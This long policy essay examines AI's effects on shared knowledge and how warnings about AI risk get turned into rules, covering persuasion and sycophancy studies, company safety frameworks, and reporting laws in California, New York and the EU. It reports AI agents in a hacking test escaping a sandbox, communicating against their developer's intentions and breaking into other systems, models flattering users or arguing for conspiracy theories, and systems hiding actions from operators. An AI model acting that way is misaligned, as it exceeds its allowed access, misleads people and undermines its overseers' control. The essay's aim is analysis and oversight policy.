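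AI can now beat expert human persuaders, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI, but they could match it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This suggests that AI wins mostly because it writes more. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

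Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's influence remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to a chatbot every day, and these experiments don't show the effect of hundreds of conversations.

The effects on elections are harder to judge. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, discuss an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election, in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots moved people about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, while political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, because someone can move 3 points on a scale and still vote the same way. The 2,306 participants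 also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that persuasion by AI also had sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

Participants in these experiments were paid to pay attention. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would spend talking to a campaign's chatbot. A popular assistant with a slight political slant might be more dangerous, because people already choose to talk to it.

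Persuasive AI would be less worrying if it worked better for true claims than for false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective as the one without safeguards in both directions.

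Their other results were more encouraging. Correcting the false claims immediately afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its power to debunk them. The remaining third came largely from true facts that the model selected or arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker would have trouble catching. When the researchers asked four newer models to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI mostly complied. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such requests, though most had not done so by early 2026.

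### Flattery

AI models also tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

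Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. On a seven-point scale, those who got a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a franker one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers more highly and were more eager to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

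Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule for number sequences with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and the user guesses "three rising even numbers". Random examples would soon include an odd number and disprove the guess, but a chatbot that chooses examples to suit the user will offer only even ones. If one rising sequence in eight is all even, a user who thinks the examples are random should multiply the odds on the wrong rule by 512 (8 × 8 × 8) after seeing three of them. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess, and people became more confident without better evidence.

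The best opposing evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI while others did not. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when they should have moved further apart if flattery makes people more extreme. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82 percent expected the opposite result.

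The two experiments are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. A flattering AI can still be better than none if it mentions something the user had missed. It probably does the most harm in a personal quarrel, where it has only the user's account.

### Reliance and lost skill

People who use AI for a task may become worse at doing it alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI did better on the first 12 problems, but after the researchers removed it for the last three, these participants solved fewer than the control group and gave up more often. Some of this gap may come from the screening rather than from AI use, because the researchers excluded people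 who couldn't do basic fractions, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers.

Checking claims is the skill that matters most for shared knowledge. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which AI helped people judge claims more accurately while they were using it. But over several weeks, they became less accurate at judging new claims alone right after using it. If that result holds up, a public that checks everything with AI could be well informed while the AI is accurate and available, but worse at judging claims without its help when it is wrong or unavailable.

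The best-known evidence from working life comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives good reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

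How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who got feedback on how they were relying on an AI assistant later performed about as well without it as people who had never had one. This kind of design may therefore keep people from losing skill without making them more skilled.

### Narrower sources and weaker evidence

In a healthy society, people check facts in different ways and catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three journalists check a claim independently and each has a 10 percent chance of missing an error. All three will miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same AI model, and it misses the error 10 percent of the time, they will all miss it one time in ten. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of this kind of "monoculture", and of a loop in which AI systems report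 news that other AI systems absorb and repeat.

Such a loop has already occurred on a small scale. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) recounts how an invented disease, "bixonimania", first appeared in papers by a researcher who did not exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI systems repeated it as fact, and so did human researchers who relied on them. The fake disease did little damage, and somebody noticed it. Errors that sound too ordinary for anyone to check are more worrying.

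Narrowing is also hard to distinguish from learning. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI brought people's choices closer together but also improved their accuracy on questions with a correct answer, so some of the agreement was good. On questions of taste or politics, similar convergence might only mean that people had consulted similar models.

AI can also make genuine evidence less convincing. Suppose footage of an event would appear 90 percent of the time if the event happened and 1 percent of the time if it did not. Someone who gave the event a 10 percent chance should be about 91 percent sure of it after seeing the footage. If good fakes raise the chance of such footage appearing without the event from 1 to 30 percent, the same person should be only 25 percent sure. The added doubt is reasonable rather than cynical, because the footage is weaker evidence than before.

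Guilty people can exploit this doubt, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but that this did not work against video. Those experiments predate the wide availability of convincing AI video, so video may no longer offer as much protection.

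### Reasons to doubt the damage

Some researchers think people exaggerate the danger of AI misinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that false content was already plentiful before AI, and that most people saw little of it while a small minority sought it out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Even Bales, who takes catastrophic risk seriously, accepts in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

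AI can also correct false beliefs, even when little is known about an event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. All 1,514 participants believed some conspiracy theory about the event. A conversation with a debunking AI lowered that belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and lowered it more than a list of known facts did. After the attack on Trump, the AI had few facts to offer, so it put more emphasis on how much was still unknown.

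The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories suggest another safeguard. People who had come to believe a theory were not much more willing to post about it, but people whose AI had argued against one became far less willing to spread it. If real users behave the same way, AI might improve what people say in public even if it leads some of them to believe false theories privately.

These are strong reasons to doubt that AI-generated propaganda has already transformed politics. They are less reassuring about flattery, lost skills and reliance on the same few models, which require no propagandist and affect people who never look for false content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence, but much of that evidence concerns fraud and abuse of particular people and doesn't show that society as a whole knows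 less.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Most arguments about AI catastrophe describe a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have made one another worse.

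This route does end in a sudden event, but the shock that reveals how fragile society has become also breaks society, so it comes too late to be a warning shot.

Bales makes a related argument about a "polycrisis", a set of crises that make one another worse. It has three parts:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment.
- Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
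- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a cyberattack on a water system would cause 10 units of harm by itself, and widespread distrust of officials would cause 5. If distrust leads people to ignore instructions to boil their water, the two together might cause 40. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to understand, so the argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence escaping control.

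Both philosophers aim to show only that a slow catastrophe is plausible, not that it is likely. Bales deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits. Harms can also offset each other. For example, people who distrust online messages are harder to defraud. A reader can reasonably accept that harms interact and still doubt that they would end civilisation.

A slow harm can need attention even if it never leads to catastrophe. In 2020 Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard described "creeping crises", which are threats to widely shared values or essential systems that build up over time and across places. Smaller incidents give advance notice and attention comes and goes, but authorities never do enough. Antibiotic resistance is an example. Doctors have known about it for decades and it contributes to a great many deaths, yet it has produced no single event comparable to the Chernobyl accident.

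### Why there is seldom a focusing event

A focusing event requires the public and officials to discover a harm at the same time. This rarely happens when shared knowledge erodes, because people become worse at checking claims gradually, with no single event for newspapers to report.

Gradual harms to shared knowledge also lack identifiable victims. Someone whose vote was changed by a chatbot can't know how they would have voted without it. Someone who ended a friendship because a chatbot flattered them may be grateful for the advice, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they will return to the chatbot. Unlike an injured patient or a hacked company, these people have no reason to complain.

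The harm also has many causes. Trust in the news media was falling in the United States long before ChatGPT, and social media, partisan politics and the decline of local newspapers are all rival explanations. A company can truthfully say that its model was one influence among many.

Finally, researchers often have no baseline. To show that AI has made people worse at judging evidence, they need to know how well people judged it before, and few countries tested this regularly. Each year's students and voters grow up with current conditions and may take them as normal, so habituation can happen without an alarming event to get used to.

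### Two scandals that did bring rules

Some episodes have nevertheless led to rules quickly. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call that sounded like Joe Biden telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for a rival candidate, had commissioned the recording. He said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

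Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which bans most calls with artificial voices unless the recipient has agreed to them. The episode had a clear date and a famous victim, and a culprit was soon identified. The FCC was also ready, since it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November and 26 state attorneys general had backed this reading of the law.

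The ruling addressed a real problem, but it covers only phone calls, so it does nothing about fake videos, misleading chatbots or growing doubt about genuine recordings. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under an older law against faking caller ID, not under the ruling. A jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily, so the calls probably did little harm to the election.

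The European case began around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of real women and some children, often in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about three million such images in 11 days. The European Commission opened an investigation in January. Legislators then added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2, 2026.

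This rule is worthwhile, but it mostly addresses a harm other than damage to shared knowledge. A fake nude humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. The same bill postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including AI meant to influence how people vote, until December 2027. In 2026, then, the EU acted on a harm with visible victims while delaying rules on a more diffuse one. Legislators did not simply trade the delay for the new rule, since the delay had other causes, including unfinished technical standards.

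The AI Act's separate requirement to label deepfakes comes closer to protecting shared knowledge. But labels can't help with flattery, lost skills or facts that a model has arranged in a misleading way.

In both cases officials already had a law or bill they could use, and the new rule closely matched the scandal. Campaigners who want broader protection can't expect to get it automatically after the next scandal. Their best chance may be to prepare a wider measure, such as compulsory testing of how models handle requests to deceive, and propose it when a narrow abuse has public attention.

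### Biology, cyber and shared knowledge compared

| | Biology | Cyber | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | First known cases | A break-in or outage | Usually none |
| Victims | Patients, whom doctors can count | Organisations and their customers | Almost everyone slightly, and few know it |
| Cause | One pathogen, perhaps of disputed origin | Usually one group of attackers | Many companies, media and habits |
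| Baseline | Disease and death records | Incomplete counts of breaches | Few consistent measurements |
| Best evidence of AI's role | Laboratory trials | AI companies' logs | Experiments on individuals |
| Chance of a focusing event | Low in any year, but it could be enormous | High, though people soon forget most of them | Low, except for scandals over one visible abuse |
| Most useful early warning | Trials of newer models | A rising number of attacks | Repeated tests of people and models |

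The evidence on shared knowledge is in one respect better than the evidence on biology, because researchers can ethically expose thousands of people to a persuasive chatbot and correct any false beliefs afterwards, whereas they can't let anyone make a dangerous virus. But it is hard to infer effects on society from experiments on individuals. If an experiment finds that a conversation moves opinions by 9 points, researchers still don't know what happens when a billion people have such conversations, argue with one another and read the news.

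### How the damage weakens other warnings

People need shared knowledge to respond to every other kind of warning, because they have to agree on what happened and what it means.

People struggle to agree on what happened even when an event is caught on camera. Costello and colleagues report that within a week of the 2024 attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 11 percent believed it. Another 12 percent believed that Democratic operatives had planned the attempt. An AI incident leaves far more room for doubt, because most of the evidence is computer logs that a company holds and few people could interpret.

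In the earlier illustration, each of six steps after an event has an 80 percent chance of success, so 26 percent of events lead to better protection. If poorer shared knowledge lowered that chance to 60 percent at three of the steps (establishing the cause, seeing the wider danger and keeping attention on it), only 11 percent of events would lead to better protection. Nobody would notice this decline from any single case, because most warnings were already failing.

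AI may also help people agree on what happened, since a chatbot can counter a rumour faster than any fact-checker. But anyone who asks ChatGPT how serious the Hugging Face break-in was is relying on a product of the company responsible for the break-in. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. Even an honest company might train its model to discuss the company's failures cautiously, and users would have no easy way to notice.

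Bales's argument about interacting harms is most convincing here because it doesn't depend on a collapse. The public only has to take somewhat longer than before to agree on what happened while the technology keeps improving. Yang and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to act before societies lose the ability to recognise the problem.

### Indicators in place of events

If a harm produces no events, somebody has to measure it. Several measurements would be practical:

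- Unaided skill: how well a new random sample of people can check fresh claims each year without AI.
- Discernment: how much more readily people believe genuine reports and recordings than fake ones.
- Agreement after a shock: how many people accept the basic facts of a major event a week later.
- Model behaviour: how often new models flatter users or agree to argue for something false.
- Variety of sources: how far different AI systems rely on the same pages when they answer a question.

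Discernment is a better measure than trust, because a fall in trust is healthy if people are rejecting more fakes. It becomes a problem when they start rejecting genuine evidence as well.

Tests of models are the cheapest, and developers could run them before release. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that flattery was increasing over time, which is useful evidence against a common fear. But tests of models can't replace tests of people, because a company can train its models to do well on a known test, and even a well-behaved model can leave people dependent on it.

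Those tests need to be large. If two surveys of 1,000 people each measure a share near 50 percent, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 percentage points. A skill that declined by one point a year could go unnoticed for over four years, by which time developers would have replaced several generations of models. With 10,000 people in each survey, the margin falls to 1.4 points, and the decline should be detectable in about two years.

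Even a clear decline would not prove that AI caused it, as the argument over the Polish doctors shows. Governments could get better evidence by introducing AI tools in randomly chosen schools or offices a year before others, then testing everyone at the end of that year without letting them use AI. They would have to do this soon, because people who have not used AI will become hard to find.

Someone must also decide how bad a reading has to be before it counts as alarming. Kasirzadeh suggests basing these thresholds on risk assessments, past trends and the views of varied experts, and updating them regularly, but proposes no numbers. Experts will probably disagree about where to set the thresholds, since nobody knows how much confusion a society can tolerate.

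A good indicator can sometimes create the event that a gradual harm lacks. In December 2001 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the first results of PISA, its international comparison of 15-year-olds' schoolwork. German students scored below average in reading, mathematics and science. Their ranking against other countries caused a national scandal that Germans still call the "PISA shock", although German schools had not suddenly got worse and the study had no earlier results to compare them with. Within three years the German states had agreed on common educational standards, and the federal government was paying for thousands of schools to stay open all day.

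## Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges someone to report, pause or add safeguards once it is met. This leaves less to chance than the German states' response to PISA, which depended on a scandal because they had never agreed what they would do if their pupils scored badly.

The people who decide what an alarming event means usually have something to lose. A company may have a product ready for release, and a minister may have recently praised that company. If they agree on a rule before any such event, nobody knows yet whose model will trigger it. This weakens Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion and not a fact, because the parties have already agreed what to conclude if a given condition is met. They can still argue about whether it has been met.

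People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on triggers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, makes this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a specific dangerous ability, its developer will have specified safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. Someone who expects the ability to appear next year can agree to this because they expect it to bring strong safeguards soon, and someone who thinks the ability will never appear can agree because they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

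### The parts of a trigger

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. It shows the six things a trigger has to settle:

- Indicator: how much a model helps a novice to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon.
- Threshold: a substantial chance of success, perhaps above 10 percent, for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no expertise.
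- Who measures: the developer's own testers at first, with outside auditors later.
- Who decides: the company's managers and perhaps its board, until a regulator takes over.
- What follows: the developer releases the model only if determined users can't get that help from it, and stores it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Otherwise it should neither release nor keep the model.
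- How it is lifted: a delay ends when the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky says much less about what evidence would justify removing the safeguards later.

The indicator is hard to measure because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon. A laboratory trial with harmless stand-in tasks, like the one Hong and colleagues ran, comes closest, but it is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests asking a human expert to play a future AI and advise novices by text, which would show where the novices most need help.

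When he was writing, developers mostly relied on quick written questions. These are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can therefore act when a model comes near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic acted on a trigger fixed in advance when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its policy required the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to determine this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not yet for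 Opus 4. No attack had prompted the change, and Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous.

The policy required proof of safety, so uncertain test results led to new safeguards. If it had required proof of danger, the same results would have led to none.

The safeguards against misuse cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI systems scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic accepted some extra computing costs and expected to block some legitimate questions by mistake.

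It also adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights filled two terabytes, for example, stealing them would take about 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second but more than two days at ten megabytes a second, which would give security staff time to notice.

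This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company acting on a trigger before any harm occurred. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Acting was easier in both cases because the company could still release its product. Anthropic's caution also looks better in hindsight, because it had about a year's experience running safeguards by the time it judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if released without safeguards.

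But Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to act. It could also remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### What companies changed as thresholds came near

Companies have revised their frameworks several times since 2023, and some of the most important changes weakened them.

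*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised the company for dropping an early promise. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic had promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken this promise, since it had adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 only provisionally. That may be a fair reading of the wording, but few people in 2023 would have expected the promise to depend on the difference between a model reaching a level and the company acting as if it had.

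Shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI had revised its own framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a main category of danger and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise, made in 2023, to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version of its policy made a much narrower promise to delay development if the company believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The new version also promised regular public reports on risk.

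Other changes went the opposite way. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and said more about models that might resist shutdown. Broadly, companies have added tests and reports, which are fairly cheap, and loosened their promises to stop, which could lose them their market position if kept.

The timing suggests that companies found their promises less attractive as they came closer to having to keep them. A more innocent explanation is that the early frameworks were guesses. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that much of this work could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Both explanations are probably partly true. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and that competition was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Karnofsky had also written that no one should expect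 voluntary promises to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It can still weaken the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

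Checking compliance is harder. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has begun to address the problem. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other on a register of AI auditors, which need not exist until 2029.

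SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Booth reported that an incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The law itself, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more complicated. It covers four kinds of incident:

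- Stolen or altered weights: someone takes, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion belong to the law's definition of catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
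- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it.

If a developer loses control of its model, a single injury is enough to make the incident reportable, and deception can be reportable even when nobody is harmed.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so deception is the only trigger it could have met. It arguably did, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure their hacking ability, not to see whether they would deceive the company. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that breaking out of a sandbox is different from deceiving someone, and that the attack didn't show a higher risk of mass casualties. The state said that the break-in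 fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his original, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Even a reportable incident could stay out of the news. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If that is the law's purpose, a threshold that excluded the year's most informative incident is a serious flaw.

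California seems likely to tighten its rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself wanted a stronger SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

### New York's later start

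Booth's article also discusses New York's RAISE Act, which could not have applied to the break-in because it was not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at about the same time. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws use essentially California's definition of an incident, and they found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it.

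The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided that the event gave evidence of a higher risk of serious harm. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, could therefore say that it would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text. By the time of the next year's main warning, lawmakers had already removed a trigger that fitted it.

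### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds details for signatories, including OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the timetable. A company must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the code sets the first deadline at five days. The reports must describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

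Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, because it did not disrupt critical infrastructure and caused no death, injury, serious property damage or violation of fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

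OpenAI reported the break-in anyway. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November the Commission had also sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

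OpenAI did not, however, file a formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software written in Ruby, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. When a threshold is this vague, the company decides in practice whether an incident crosses it.

The European system still worked better than California's in this case, because a regulator received a report and could demand more. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

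### Warning scales and emergency plans

Reporting laws mostly define which incidents must be reported. A warning scale ranks incidents by severity so that officials can respond in proportion.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the scale takes into account how incidents develop, with signs that may appear first in controlled research, then in products, and eventually across many systems. The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. At level 3, several signs may have appeared together, but operators can still intervene and correct the system. At level 4, they may be losing that ability. The system may be hiding what it does or working against its safety mechanisms, and it may already have done real harm.

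IST wants the scale to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. No level obliges anyone to act, so the scale would become a trigger only if a government attached duties to its levels, as an emergency plan does.

American nuclear plants provide a model. Since the Three Mile Island accident, their operators have sorted emergencies into four classes, from "unusual event" to "general emergency", using conditions that each plant writes down beforehand. Operators must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. In a general emergency they must also recommend steps to protect the public, such as evacuation. The US government adopted a comparable scale for cyberattacks in 2016, with levels from 0 to 5. Federal agencies had to set up a joint group to coordinate their response to any attack at level 3 or above.

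Few responses to AI incidents are fixed in advance. SB 53's 24-hour rule leaves the developer to work out which authority to notify. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A plan could have named an official to call and set a deadline for doing so. It could also say who may order a shutdown and which logs the company must keep.

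The 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted for its most severe alerts after the break-in comes closer to an emergency plan. Staff must stop by default, so nobody has to convince others to stop.

### The same break-in under each set of rules

The table compares what each system would require after the Hugging Face break-in and after a hypothetical version in which the agents also crashed a clinic's computers and one patient suffered a serious injury. It includes New York's law as if it were already in force.

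| Rules | The break-in as it happened | With one serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report, according to the state | Report within 15 days |
| New York | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours |
| EU | Probably a report, within five days under the code | The same deadline, with less doubt that it applies |
| IST scale | Level 3, with some signs of level 4; no duty | Closer to level 4; no duty |

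OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20. If these reporting rules had applied, the deadline would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 under the European code and August 4 in California. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so none of these deadlines would have made it act faster. The practical value of a legal duty would be to make less willing companies report too and answer follow-up questions.

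The incident's level on IST's scale is debatable. OpenAI could shut the agents down, which points to level 3. But the agents had been communicating against the company's intentions and had already broken into another company's systems, so a cautious official might choose level 4. If a level 4 rating obliged a government to suspend OpenAI's tests, the company would have a strong reason to argue for level 3.

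The state laws treat the two versions very differently, even though the agents behave the same way in both. Whether a patient is injured depends largely on luck, such as which computers share a network. Dillon and Tinsley found that people judge a manager leniently when only luck prevented a failure, and these laws make the same leniency a rule. The European code is better designed in this respect, because a serious breach counts even if no one is hurt.

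### High thresholds and false alarms

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, told Booth that the states had set their reporting thresholds so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". A reporting law with a high threshold is nearly useless as a source of warnings, because any incident that meets it will probably be in the news already.

GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses, and to models that a company is still training, testing or using internally. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), already define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not, though they note that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

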